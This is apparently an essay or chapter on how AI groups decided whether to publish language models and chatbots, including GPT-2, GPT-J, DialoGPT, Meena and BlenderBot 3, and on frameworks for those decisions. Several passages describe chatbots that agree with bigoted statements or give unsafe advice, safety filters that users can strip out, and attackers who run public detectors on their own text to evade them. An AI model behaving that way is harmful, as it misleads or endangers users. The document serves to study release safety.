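On the code page, Keskar and colleagues asked people not to use CTRL to encourage or make money from violence, hatred, environmental harm, human-rights abuses or anything that ruins people's mental or physical health. The licence was permissive, and the paper acknowledged that this code of conduct had "no legal force". Its purpose was to make users think. The researchers also asked users to email them about how they were using the model. This could tell them about unexpected uses by honest people, but spammers were unlikely to report what they were doing.

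### Does publication help defenders more than attackers?

Zellers and Socher both relied on reasoning from computer security, where publishing a flaw often makes everyone safer. Shevlane and Dafoe examined whether it carries over to AI. They asked how much a publication adds to what attackers can do, how much it adds to what defenders can do, and which effect is larger. For attackers, the answer depends on:

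- whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or from one another;
- whether they would notice the publication and understand it;
- how much more work, money or knowledge they would need before they could do harm;
- whether they could turn defensive knowledge, such as the design of a detector, into a better attack.

For defenders, it depends on:

- whether they already knew about the problem or could have found it themselves;
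- whether they can understand and use what the researchers publish;
- how many more people would start working on a solution;
- whether an effective solution exists;
- how much it costs to put the solution in place, and whether people will adopt it.

Publishing a flaw in a web browser does little harm once the browser's maker has had time to write and distribute a patch, and it teaches other programmers something. The maker can often write the patch within weeks. Users' computers install it automatically, and it removes the flaw completely. Attackers may well find the flaw without help anyway, since new flaws keep turning up in software and finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery.

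If a laboratory publishes the weights of a model that writes convincing comments, the people who gain most are those who can run the model but could not have built it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". These people exploit the ordinary assumption that a fluent comment comes from a person who means it. Nobody can patch that assumption, and people would not want to lose it, because conversation depends on it. A public warning may make readers distrust true information as well.

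Public detectors help defenders, but attackers can also run them on their own text and post only what passes. The Grover team tried this and found the remaining articles harder to detect until they trained the detector on many such articles. Defenders may also need a published model less than advocates of release supposed. Facebook, for example, employed many AI researchers who could have built a similar model themselves, while a small group of spammers could not have.

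Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases. They left out the other benefits of open science, which might still outweigh that harm, and their main analysis covers only deliberate misuse. In an appendix, they considered a generator that writes racist text unprompted, and observed that researchers could fix the model itself, before or after publication. The defensive case for openness is therefore stronger for prejudice in a model than for propaganda, because an outsider who finds the prejudice can try to correct it.

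### EleutherAI's reply

The fullest answer from advocates of open release came from EleutherAI, a group of volunteers. It formed on the chat service Discord in July 2020 to reproduce GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only through hosted access. One founder, Connor Leahy, had trained a copy of GPT-2 as a student but decided not to publish it. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI later told the US Senate that the founders thought OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-3 had stifled innovation and research into such models' limits and biases. In 2021 the group published GPT-J, which had 6 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

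EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* (2021) argued for release so that researchers could learn how large language models worked while they were still fairly harmless. The group expected that the first AI powerful enough to transform society might be little more than a larger version of existing language models. Researchers could not examine a network's internal workings through a hosted service, and those with little money could not train large models themselves, though some abilities appeared only in such models. EleutherAI was confident that models of GPT-3's size were not "world-endingly dangerous", because GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe.

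Shevlane and Dafoe compared the effects of publication on misuse, while EleutherAI was mainly concerned about losing control of much more powerful AI, so their analysis does not refute EleutherAI's argument. But a model far too weak to cause a global catastrophe can still help someone harass people or fill a website with spam. To justify releasing GPT-J, EleutherAI also needed to address those harms.

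EleutherAI argued that withholding models would not prevent the harms. It thought OpenAI had done more than 99 per cent of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, which showed others how simple such a model was to build. It also guessed that the most dangerous 1 per cent of malicious users would cause more than 99 per cent of the harm, and that they could pay for their own models. It gave no data for either figure. Shevlane and Dafoe had argued for counting all likely wrongdoers, including the many with less money and skill. Publishing a model the size of GPT-J adds little to the damage if a few governments do nearly all of it, but much more if thousands of petty fraudsters do a large share.

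Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They wanted researchers to ask what they would like the whole field to decide, because a hundred groups that each regard their own contribution as trivial can together give everyone access. EleutherAI could reply that the field had no way to make such a decision together. Several companies and laboratories in different countries had already built models of this kind. EleutherAI also regarded putting a model behind a paid service as an easy way for a company to claim that it had contributed to safety.

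EleutherAI expected open release to carry risks. In VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*, Leahy predicted that companies would reproduce biases if they put such models into products without wider study, and he hoped that academics with access would do that research. The group would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. Such a model would be more than 160,000 times the size of GPT-J, and EleutherAI did not say at what size between the two it would stop releasing models.

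## The case for partial release with a warning: notes issued with chatbots

OpenAI worried mainly about people who would use GPT-2 to deceive others. A chatbot can do harm even when nobody misuses it, by insulting the person talking to it. Shevlane and Dafoe thought outsiders could help to correct this kind of fault. In 2019 and 2020, several groups published all or part of a chatbot with a release note, a statement of the model's risks, limits and intended use. Some put the note in a blog post, others in a section of a paper or a few lines on a code page.

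In May 2019, when it was still unusual to treat publication as an ethical question, Hugging Face, a company that distributes language-processing software, published a post called "Ethical Analysis of the Open Sourcing of a State-of-the-Art Conversational AI". Zhang and colleagues describe the code the company released as a way to train chatbots based on GPT-2, with the best results of the time on a standard competition task.

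### DialoGPT

Microsoft released DialoGPT on 1 November 2019, four days before OpenAI released the full GPT-2. Zhang and colleagues built several versions by training GPT-2 further on Reddit conversations, and the largest started from a size of GPT-2 that OpenAI had released only that August. They first tried to clean the conversations by removing replies that contained phrases from a long blocklist and excluding many Reddit forums likely to be offensive.

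Microsoft published the model's weights in three sizes on its code page, along with code for collecting the data and training it. It held back the decoder, which turns the model's probabilities into replies, because the model still sometimes produced "moderately toxic/inappropriate responses". It said it was working on a decoder that would prevent them. A live demo with toxicity controls was open by invitation only.

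In their paper's section on risks, Zhang and colleagues warned that DialoGPT might offend people and might reproduce gender and other biases from its data. They also warned that the chatbot might agree with an unethical or offensive statement, or disagree with a decent one. Dinan and colleagues later called such agreement the yea-sayer effect. It is easy to miss because the reply itself can be polite, and a list of banned words will not catch a reply like "I agree".

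Zhang and colleagues said that such problems were already known in chatbots trained on large collections of real conversations, and that a major motive for the release was to help researchers study them. They warned that DialoGPT might agree with bigoted statements but didn't report how often it did, because their tests measured whether replies were relevant, informative and human-like. The warning may have been added after the release, since the current text of the paper links to a copy of the model that Microsoft announced in March 2020.

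Microsoft left much of the study of bias in DialoGPT to the people who built on it, as OpenAI had largely done in its model card for GPT-2.

### What the missing decoder prevented

Zhang and colleagues wrote on DialoGPT's project page that "the onus of decoder implementation resides with the user". In the next sentence they pointed readers to decoders by other people, including a ten-line one from Hugging Face. The paper ends by describing DialoGPT as "fully open-sourced and easy to deploy".

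Microsoft also listed substitutes on its code page, directly below its explanation for withholding the original. An update dated 6 January 2020, just over nine weeks after the launch, links to several programs, including one that runs DialoGPT as a bot on the messaging service Telegram. In March the company announced that it had put the models on Hugging Face's site, where users could chat with them by running a few lines of code. Microsoft's *DialoGPT large*, the page for the largest version, supplies that code. Microsoft had in effect released what it said it could not, but it left the old statement on the code page.

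The omission therefore stopped hardly anyone, because using the weights required installing Microsoft's software, and anyone who could do that could also copy ten lines of code.

It may even have made things slightly worse, because a decoder is a good place to put a filter. Zhang and colleagues had a decoder that drew 16 candidate replies to each message. A second model, trained to work backwards, then picked the reply r that gave the highest value of

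P(message | r),

which is the probability of the user's message given the reply. This weeds out bland replies, since "I don't know" could follow almost any message and so makes no particular one likely. A similar step could throw out offensive candidates before the user sees them. Microsoft's demo already had toxicity controls, while a ten-line script has little room for any. Had Microsoft published a decoder with its controls switched on, many users would probably have left them on, if only because removing them takes effort.

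Leaving out the decoder did more to shift responsibility from Microsoft, which supplied the weights, to whoever added the last ten lines of code and made the chatbot. On the code page, Microsoft said it was not responsible for anything other people generated with the system, and Zhang and colleagues added that no inappropriate output reflected their views or the company's. Microsoft may have wanted this distance after Tay, though it did not give that as a reason.

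The omission made DialoGPT slightly harder for other researchers to evaluate. When Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) compared it with Meena, Google's new chatbot, in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, they had to write their own decoder. They followed Microsoft's published description and adapted code by Wolf and colleagues. They could not try the re-ranking step because Microsoft had not yet released the backward model. DialoGPT scored poorly, and they reported the result with a caveat about the decoder.

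The caveat mattered because the choice of decoder can change how people rate a chatbot. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues at Facebook (2020) reported that raters were evenly split between Meena and a Facebook model with a standard decoder. When the researchers kept the same weights but made the decoder write longer replies, raters preferred the Facebook model by 75 per cent to 25.

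### Meena

Google announced Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, in January 2020. Google had trained it for 30 days on 2,048 processor cores, using 341 gigabytes of text from social media. *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) said that safety and bias were "a key focus area" and that Google was not releasing a demo because of the challenges involved. Google was still evaluating the risks and benefits of publishing the weights, and might do so "in the coming months".

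They did not describe what an unsafe reply looked like or which biases they had found. In the paper, Adiwardana and colleagues reported removing training messages that a commercial classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, had flagged as potentially unsafe or offensive. During testing, another classifier screened Meena's replies before anyone saw them.

That screening gives Google a better argument for withholding the weights than the one its researchers made. Anyone with the weights could have run Meena without the classifier, so publishing them would have released a less safe chatbot than the one Google had tested.

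The same argument does not apply to the demo, which Google could have run on its own servers with the classifier in place. Oddly, the company ruled out a demo for the time being but remained open to publishing the weights, which it could never have recalled. It may have been worried about its reputation, since every reply in a public demo would have carried Google's name, as Tay's messages had carried Microsoft's.

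Google published transcripts of Meena's conversations, which allowed some comparison. Roller and colleagues showed raters a Meena transcript beside one from a Facebook model and asked which speaker they would prefer to talk to for a long conversation. But Google had removed some toxic conversations from the published set. It also did not release its standard set of test conversations or the exact wording of the question it asked its raters. Outsiders could get some idea of how pleasant Meena was, but they lacked the transcripts most relevant to Google's reason for withholding Meena.

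They also could not check the main scientific result. Adiwardana and colleagues found that the better a version of Meena predicted text, the more sensible and specific people judged its replies to be. Perplexity, the measure of prediction, accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in ratings between versions. This suggested that researchers could approach human conversation just by improving prediction. But Roller and colleagues' largest model predicted text better than their middle-sized one, and raters found the middle-sized one more engaging, by 56 per cent to 44. The two groups had used different data, decoders and questions, and without access to Meena, nobody outside Google could work out which difference mattered.

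*How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?* (2022) ran into the same obstacle. The researchers wanted to test Meena but could not get access to it, so they tested Facebook's chatbot instead, running it on their own computer, where each reply took about 30 seconds.

Google did avoid the harm it was worried about, since nobody could turn Meena into a Telegram bot that insulted people.

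### BlenderBot

Facebook released BlenderBot in April 2020 and withheld very little. Roller and colleagues published weights in three sizes, the largest with 9.4 billion parameters, along with conversation logs, the code and data for the final stage of training, and their evaluation code. Unlike Microsoft, they also supplied a script for chatting with the model, with a built-in safety filter.

Roller and colleagues' paper gives several pages to the faults of their chatbot, BlenderBot, which contradicted itself, repeated stock phrases and made up facts. Alongside flattering conversations, they printed what they called "lemon-picked" ones, chosen to show it at its worst. In these, BlenderBot put Georgia in the American Midwest and described a Polish-born AI researcher as an Italian footballer. They also warned that their tests made the chatbot look better than it was. The test conversations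 were short and opened with "Hi!", so they rarely went deep enough to expose these errors.

They acknowledged that BlenderBot could use toxic or biased language and that they had "not mitigated all safety issues". In earlier work they had experimented with reducing gender bias, but they had not added the method to this system. They also explained that filtering would not be enough, because classifiers make mistakes and even a chatbot trained on clean text tends to copy from the current conversation, so a user can provoke it with an offensive message. Unlike Microsoft and Google, they published counts of unsafe replies, though only for the smallest model, which was about a hundredth the size of the largest.

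Roller and colleagues also noticed that BlenderBot often agreed with people. If a user had a dog, it said it had one too, and it claimed to like the same bands. They discussed this under repetition, and thought it could be engaging but wanted some control over it. Zhang and colleagues had treated a similar habit as an ethical risk. The tendency is harmless when the subject is music but dangerous when the user says something hateful, and Roller and colleagues did not make that connection.

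Roller and colleagues called releasing models "the most reliable way to enable full insight into their capabilities". They hoped other researchers would help understand and fix the safety problems, and recommended their own models for that work.

| Chatbot | Published | Held back | Harms named | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT, November 2019 | Weights, training code | Decoder; demo by invitation only | Offensive replies, bias, agreement with unethical statements | Toxic replies, for withholding the decoder; research into such faults, for releasing the rest |
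| Meena, January 2020 | Paper, selected conversations | Weights, demo, test conversations | Safety and bias, without details | Unsolved problems of safety and bias |
| BlenderBot, April 2020 | Weights, code, data, logs, chat script with a filter | Nothing of importance | Toxic and biased language, invented facts, contradictions | Release gives the fullest insight, and others can help with the faults |

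These notes deal mostly with offensive or false sentences, and hardly at all with the reader's state of mind. One sample conversation in the Meena paper begins with a user who is "quite depressed" and asks for cheering up. Meena tells some jokes, then keeps repeating one punchline until the user writes "i think i broke you". Adiwardana and colleagues chose the conversation to illustrate repetition, which they sensibly addressed by adding a rule that rejects a reply if it shares a long sequence of words with an earlier one. They did not discuss what a chatbot should do when a user says they are depressed.

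### Safety recipes

Six months after BlenderBot's release, Xu and colleagues at Facebook tried to fix some of the faults the company had disclosed. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), they compared several methods, including removing unsafe text from the training data and adding separate classifiers for unsafe language and sensitive topics.

Anyone who has a chatbot's weights can remove a separate safety classifier, so Xu and colleagues also tested "baked-in" safety. They trained the chatbot itself to respond to unsafe conversation with a stock safe reply or, in another version, a change of subject. People who downloaded the model could still train this behaviour out, but that takes more work than removing a classifier.

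The researchers could adjust how readily the model gave its stock replies. These are their results for the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot, in per cent.

| Setting | Replies to Reddit messages that a classifier flagged as unsafe | Stock replies to Reddit messages | Stock replies in friendly conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 17.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 50.4 | 1.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 83.4 | 2.3 |

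At the highest setting, the model produced very few replies that the classifier flagged, but it deflected five out of six Reddit messages with stock replies. It rarely did this in friendly conversations. These figures depend on what the classifier can detect, however, and it may miss a polite reply that agrees with something vile.

*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* only partly supports the case for release. Roller and colleagues had hoped that publishing BlenderBot would help the research community fix it, but Facebook's own staff did the work in this paper, and they would have had the model anyway. By 2021 Dinan and colleagues could survey a growing body of research on chatbot safety. Public models must have made some of that research easier, but the survey does not show how much would have happened without them.

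### Model cards

Each group wrote its note in its own way, so readers could not easily tell what it had left out. Mitchell and colleagues had already proposed a standard form in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They wanted developers to publish a card with every trained model, so that other developers, policymakers and possible users could compare models on ethical grounds as well as on performance. A card has nine sections:

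- Model details: who made the model, when, which version it is and under what licence.
- Intended use: what the developers built it for.
- Factors: the groups of people and the conditions for which its performance might differ.
- Metrics: how the developers measured performance.
- Evaluation data: what they tested it on.
- Training data: what it learned from.
- Quantitative analyses: the results, broken down by the factors above.
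- Ethical considerations: for example, as *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) explains, any sensitive data, the risks the developers foresaw and what they did about them.
- Caveats and recommendations: anything else a user should know.

Mitchell and colleagues illustrated model cards with a model that detects smiles and another that detects toxic comments. Both models sort their inputs into categories, so a developer can count the errors for each group of people and compare them. Counting errors is harder for a chatbot, because most messages have many acceptable replies and whether a reply is harmful can depend on who is asking.

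The form would still have improved the chatbot notes. Under the heading for quantitative analyses, Microsoft would have had to give a figure for toxic replies or leave a visible gap, and Google would have needed more than two sentences on ethical considerations. But a developer can put very little in a card. On its page for *DialoGPT large*, Microsoft gave a sample conversation and code for chatting, and sent readers to the code page for full details.

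Developers also have a commercial reason to write model cards. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), which analyzed 32,000 cards, found that they had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded the models. But this also gives companies a reason to make the cards attractive, and listing the ways a chatbot might insult its users doesn't make a card more attractive.

*"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024), a review of the format, raises the concern that cards may serve practitioners and regulators better than the people a model's output affects. Chatbots illustrate the problem. A programmer who connected DialoGPT to Telegram could read Microsoft's warning first, but the people who talked to the bot would see it only if the programmer passed it on.

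Even so, the notes were worth writing. They took only a few paragraphs, and from them other researchers could learn which faults to test for and developers could learn the risks of using the models. Zhang and colleagues' warning about agreement was especially useful, because someone trying the model for an afternoon might not have noticed the problem. A lab could give such warnings without withholding anything. Facebook released more than Microsoft and gave a fuller warning, and its filtered chat script probably protected more users than Microsoft's decision to leave out the decoder.

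## The case for structured deliberation: value-sensitive design

The researchers behind DialoGPT, Meena and BlenderBot described their chatbots' faults but said little about how they had decided what to publish. In July 2021 Emily Dinan, who had helped build BlenderBot, and six co-authors proposed a procedure for making that decision. Dinan and two of the others worked at Facebook, and the rest included computer scientists at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh and an independent ethics adviser. A year later Meta, Facebook's renamed parent company, used the procedure for a chatbot it opened to the American public.

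### Three ways for a chatbot to do harm

Dinan and colleagues cite research showing that people relate to a chatbot differently than to a website, partly because designers give it human features. Users may therefore turn to a chatbot in a crisis. The paper sorts a chatbot's failures by the role it plays in the conversation.

- **Instigator effect:** the chatbot itself produces harmful content, as Tay did when it posted that feminists should burn in hell. The harm can depend on who is listening. A chatbot called Alana, reading out a newspaper article, announced that Santa Claus was dead, which would upset only a child.
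- **Yea-sayer effect:** the chatbot agrees with a user's harmful statement or fails to object to it. When researchers told Microsoft's chatbot Zo that women exaggerate their problems at work, it answered "Heck women:(". Dinan and colleagues also named this effect after ELIZA, which turned users' words back on them without any grasp of what they meant.
- **Impostor effect:** the chatbot gives unsafe advice when somebody's safety is at stake, for example in a medical emergency or a fire, or when a user talks of self-harm. In a 2018 study of voice assistants, a participant told Siri about taking the opioid OxyContin for back pain and asked how many drinks would be safe that evening. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the participant concluded that drinking was fine until then. The researchers rated the potential harm as death.

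Cleaner training data does little about the yea-sayer and impostor effects, because a chatbot has to recognise the situation it is in to avoid them. Dinan and colleagues suggested training a separate program to spot dangerous situations and give a reply written by experts, such as the emergency services number. They supplied automatic tests for the first two effects, but for the impostor effect they knew of no public tool that could detect such situations in conversations with a chatbot.

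### Values, dams and flows

For the decision about release, they drew on value-sensitive design, a method that the information scientist Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed. Friedman defines values broadly, as "what a person or group of people consider important in life", so the word covers comfort and privacy as well as moral principles. As Dinan and colleagues summarise the method, designers move back and forth between three kinds of work:

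- Conceptual: they think about whom the technology will affect, what those people value and which trade-offs would be right.
- Empirical: they find out what people value and do, through surveys, interviews, experiments and measurements of behaviour.
- Technical: they examine how the technology itself supports a value or gets in its way.

The paper's main illustration is an imaginary companion chatbot for lonely people, which is available at any hour and could comfort millions. To improve it, the developer might want to record intimate conversations, which would reduce users' privacy. Users might also come to depend on it, see less of other people and lose patience with friends who are sometimes busy. If the chatbot always told people what they most wanted to hear, it might be addictive, and Dinan and colleagues ask, without answering, whether such a product would need to be regulated like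 a drug or whether users should judge for themselves. They observe that if the chatbot comforts millions and harms a handful, somebody who adds up benefits may approve of it, while somebody who puts individual rights first may not.

Designers can sometimes make progress without settling that argument, by using a rule of thumb called "value dams and flows". A value dam rules out a feature that even a small share of people strongly oppose. A value flow is a feature that many people value, and designers look for these among the options that remain. Dinan and colleagues compare the procedure to constrained optimisation in machine learning. In symbols, the designers look for features f that

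maximise s(f), subject to o(f) ≤ d,

where s(f) is the share of people who value the feature, o(f) is the share who strongly oppose it and d is a limit that the designers set.

In an invented example, the developers of a companion chatbot ask 100 older people who live alone about three possible features. They have decided beforehand to drop any feature that more than 5 per cent strongly oppose.

| Feature (invented figures) | Like it | Neutral or mildly against | Strongly oppose it |
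|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a relative a weekly report on the user's mood | 78 | 13 | 9 |
| Remembers earlier conversations | 70 | 27 | 3 |
| Suggests local clubs and classes | 55 | 44 | 1 |

The weekly report is the most popular feature, but the developers' rule requires them to drop it because nine people strongly oppose it. In interviews, several of the nine explain that the relative who would receive the report also controls their money, and that they would stop speaking frankly to the chatbot. They stand to lose much more than most of the 78 supporters would gain. The developers start with the memory feature instead. They also look for a technical substitute for the report, perhaps one that users can read, edit and choose whether to send, and ask the same 100 people about it.

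The result depends on the limit and on whom the developers ask. A limit of 10 per cent would have allowed the report. If nine in every hundred older people object and the developers interview only 20, they have about a 15 per cent chance (0.91²⁰) of meeting no objector. Dinan and colleagues also cite surveys in which white men rated the same behaviour as less risky than women and non-white men did, so a team's own sense of danger may be a poor guide to what its users would accept.

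### Eight elements and two releases

Dinan and colleagues divide the decision to release a model into eight elements and apply them to two hypothetical cases. In the first, researchers have trained a chatbot with several billion parameters, mostly on English conversations from the internet, and want to publish its weights so that other academics can reproduce and extend the work. In the second, they also want to let people try the chatbot on a website.

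| Element | What the researchers work out | Publishing the weights | Running a small demo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | What the release is for, and what else people might do with it | Others build on the research; somebody might also build a product | Collecting conversations with users' consent, or showing the public what chatbots can do |
| Audience | Who will use the model, including people the group did not have in mind | Mostly people with technical skill, in numbers that are hard to predict | The general public, in numbers that the group controls |
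| Envisioned impact | Which benefits and harms could follow | Review what followed from similar work; ask how a science-fiction author would turn it into a dystopia | The same |
| Impact investigation | How often the model misbehaves, and when | Automatic tests or human raters | The same, and a trial with a small group that resembles the expected users |
| Wider viewpoints | What experts and affected people outside the team think | Conversations with researchers elsewhere, or a workshop | Comments from people in the trial |
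| Policies | Which rules would limit harm and preserve the benefits | A restrictive licence, release on request or staged release | An age limit, a password, a cap on users, and the option of withdrawing access |
| Transparency | What people need to know before they use the model | A model card, with any test results | A short notice of who runs the chatbot, what it is for, its possible harms and where to complain |
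| Feedback | How people report problems, and how the reports lead to changes | A well-monitored page for reporting faults | A way to report problems from within the chat |

Under intended use, researchers also have to ask whether they need to release the model as planned, which is probably the most useful question on the list. A group that wants to show the public what a chatbot can do needs only a demo. If it wants other researchers to study the model's internal workings, it has to share the weights, but perhaps only with people who ask for them.

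Each answer affects the others. Visitors to a demo know less about chatbots than people who download weights, so a technical model card would be of little use. Dinan and colleagues cite a study in which medium-length privacy notices informed people best, and suggest that people skim longer ones. They also want the notice to make clear that the user is talking to a machine. Release on request could limit unintended uses, but somebody has to read and judge the applications. The Grover team had done this largely by searching Google for applicants' names.

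If Microsoft had worked through the table before publishing DialoGPT, it would at least have had to think about the people who later encountered the chatbot on Telegram.

### What the paper left out

Dinan and colleagues placed several kinds of harm outside the scope of their paper:

- Performance bias, where a system works worse for some groups. A program that detects offensive language may, for example, wrongly flag African American English.
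- Privacy leaks, where people extract private information that a model picked up in training. Users of Lee-Luda, a Korean chatbot, had recently accused it of exposing personal information.
- Environmental cost, mainly the electricity that training consumes.
- Trust and relationships, since users may form human-like bonds with a chatbot, which could be good or bad for them.

Dinan and colleagues wanted to focus on more immediate harms to users. That is a fair limit for a set of tests, but researchers deciding on a release need to consider the other harms too. The last exclusion is the strangest, because the companion example illustrates the danger of depending on a chatbot. Dinan and colleagues identified that danger clearly but gave researchers no way to test for it.

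They did not expect any list to be complete. They wanted to base safety on resilience rather than "the absence of risk". By resilience they meant the ability of users, developers and technology together to anticipate new threats and changes in values. In one of their examples, a chatbot tells a lonely user to go out and meet friends, which is normally good advice but would have been illegal to follow in most countries during the Covid-19 pandemic. They therefore recommended designs that developers can adjust quickly and regular reports from users.

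Resilience works much better for a demo than for published weights, because a developer who runs the chatbot can quickly correct it for everybody. Dinan and colleagues concede that the impact of published weights may be hard to control. Researchers can issue a corrected version, but nobody has to switch to it. Resilience also suits some of the three effects better than others. Developers can learn from a rude reply with little harm to the person who received it, but it would be hard to defend learning from a fatal answer about opioids.

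### No threshold and nobody to refuse

If researchers work through all eight elements and find that their chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in every 10,000 conversations, the paper has no figure to show whether that is too often. The paper also names nobody who could stop a release that the researchers wanted. Outside experts and affected communities give advice, but the researchers decide. Dinan and colleagues wrote that the procedure was "not meant to block the release of beneficial research except in extreme circumstances". They did not define such circumstances, and whether a release is beneficial is one of the things the researchers are supposed to be finding out.

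Dinan and colleagues left the release decision open for several reasons. People and cultures disagree about what is offensive and which trade-offs are worth making. The effects of research may take decades to appear, and methods for measuring a harm may not exist yet or may cost more than a small laboratory can afford. People also tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains, so Dinan and colleagues warned against deciding on imagined harms alone. They wanted researchers to work on reducing harm.

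These are good arguments against setting one figure for every laboratory, but a laboratory can still set its own limit before it runs any tests, as the developers did in the invented survey. A value dam needs such a limit to work. If researchers see the results before setting a limit, they will be tempted to find them acceptable. Dinan and colleagues described value dams but did not include one among the eight elements.

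The lack of anyone with the power to block a release is easier to excuse. Seven researchers could not give anybody authority over other people's laboratories, and a voluntary procedure that included a veto might have attracted few groups. Still, they could have recommended that each group name someone outside the project who was free to refuse a release. After Tay, Miller and colleagues had already asked for review boards.

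### The 2022 revision

The same seven authors published a shorter version in September 2022 at SIGDIAL, a conference on dialogue systems. *Guiding the Release of Safer E2E Conversational AI through Value Sensitive Design* (Bergman, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2022) kept the eight elements and both imaginary releases. It dropped the names of the three effects but still described the behaviour, and added a chatbot that becomes defensive when a user corrects it. It left out the tests and referred readers to a separate paper on them.

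The new version also dropped the list of exclusions. Privacy leaks, energy use, biased filters and users' attachment to chatbots now appeared in the main account of what can go wrong. This was an improvement, since researchers following the new version would at least come across these harms before deciding. Bergman and colleagues also gave more attention to the drawbacks of caution. A chatbot that refuses to discuss medicine cannot pass on even the general advice that public health websites offer. To bring in wider viewpoints, they now suggested approaching advocacy groups where possible.

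Bergman and colleagues dropped the sentence about not blocking research, along with a statement that the procedure was not meant to be prescriptive. They did not explain why, and may have been saving space. They still set no threshold and gave nobody the power to refuse.

### BlenderBot 3

By then Meta had tried out the 2021 version. On 5 August 2022 it released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that could search the internet and remember what a user had told it. The largest version had 175 billion parameters, about 58 times as many as BlenderBot 2. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) said they had followed the framework of Dinan and colleagues in deciding on the release, and they thanked Dinan for her advice.

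Meta faced both imaginary cases at once and chose different policies for different parts of the release. It published the weights of the 3-billion- and 30-billion-parameter versions, but researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for access to the largest version. Shuster and colleagues reasoned, as OpenAI had with GPT-2, that larger models would be easier to misuse. They also published their code, a model card and a training log.

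The demo followed most of the other elements:

- Intended use: Meta wanted conversations with ordinary people, so that researchers could learn to make chatbots better and safer. Users had to acknowledge that the demo was for research and entertainment only.
- Audience: only adults in the United States could use it.
- Impact: Shuster and colleagues ran several safety tests and reported that the chatbot still produced some toxic replies.
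- Policies: users had to agree not to provoke offensive statements deliberately. A filter checked both their messages and the chatbot's replies, and changed the subject if it judged either to be unsafe. For self-harm and medical subjects such as Covid, the chatbot gave prepared answers, as Dinan and colleagues had recommended.
- Transparency: a page of questions and answers explained the risks. Users could click on a reply to see whether it came from an internet search and what the chatbot had searched for.
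- Feedback: users could mark any reply with a thumb up or down and give a reason. Meta also supplied an email address.

There is less evidence that Meta sought wider viewpoints. It mentioned workshops it had helped to organise, but the adviser whom Shuster and colleagues thanked for help with release decisions was a colleague who had written the framework. Meta also went well beyond a "small-scale" demo. Dinan and colleagues had suggested a password and a cap on the number of users, but Meta admitted any American adult who accepted the terms.

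Before the announcement, Meta had attracted some early users with a small advertising campaign. They had marked about 15 of the largest model's 9,197 replies (0.16 per cent) as rude or inappropriate, too few to reveal much about what a larger group would find.

Shuster and colleagues argued that real conversations with people were perhaps the best test of safety. Meta AI added in its launch announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), that researchers could not predict or simulate every conversation. Both points are reasonable, but Dinan and colleagues had wanted researchers to investigate the impact before release, with a small group if necessary, and Meta instead made the public release a large part of the investigation.

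### What happened in public

Problems appeared within the first weekend. *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) reported that Jeff Horwitz, a Wall Street Journal journalist, had posted screenshots in which BlenderBot 3 maintained that Donald Trump was still president and described Jews as "overrepresented among America's super rich". The chatbot also told people that it was a Christian.

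Microsoft had withdrawn Tay within a day, but Meta kept BlenderBot 3 running. In a note added to the announcement, Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, called the offensive replies painful to see but said that public demos were important for building robust systems. Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations, and users had marked only 0.11 per cent of replies as inappropriate.

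Meta had a better reason than Microsoft to keep its chatbot online. Tay learned from its users as they talked to it, whereas Meta planned to retrain BlenderBot 3 later in large batches and could remove bad examples first. Shuster and colleagues described a method for removing them that judged each user's whole record instead of single messages. In a test where half the users were trolls, the best version of this method reduced the error rate to 12 per cent, from 31 per cent with ordinary training. They also wrote that nobody should deploy a model trained on the new conversations until researchers had studied its safety sufficiently. This was the closest they came to a stopping rule, though they did not say what result would count as safe enough.

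Meyer (2022), writing from Berlin, accepted in *'It is painful to see some of these offensive responses'* that a chatbot had to be tested with the public somewhere before becoming a product, but he was more critical of the choice of audience. By admitting only Americans, Meta limited its immediate risk, since it avoided countries such as Germany, where the law treats Holocaust denial much more seriously. But it would learn little about users in other countries, and it risked building later products around Americans. Dinan and colleagues had asked researchers to consider how audiences differ between cultures.

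Pineau's figure of 0.11 per cent turned out to be a poor measure of how the chatbot behaved. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) examined 227,637 conversations from the demo's first three and a half months. Users had marked 0.10 per cent of replies as inappropriate. Paid judges, three for each message, found 1.1 per cent of a sample inappropriate, about eleven times the users' rate. The judges also rated 46 per cent of the replies that users had marked as inappropriate as good.

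The chatbot gave about twelve replies in an average conversation, so a rate of 1.1 per cent meant one inappropriate reply for every seven or eight conversations. Xu and colleagues classed about 30 per cent of participants as adversarial, meaning that they sent toxic messages or tried to trip the chatbot up, even though every user had promised not to provoke it. The researchers counted a conversation as adversarial if the filter flagged more than 5 per cent of its messages, a threshold they admitted was fairly arbitrary. The judges found 2.4 per cent of replies inappropriate in the adversarial conversations, compared with 0.6 per cent in the rest.

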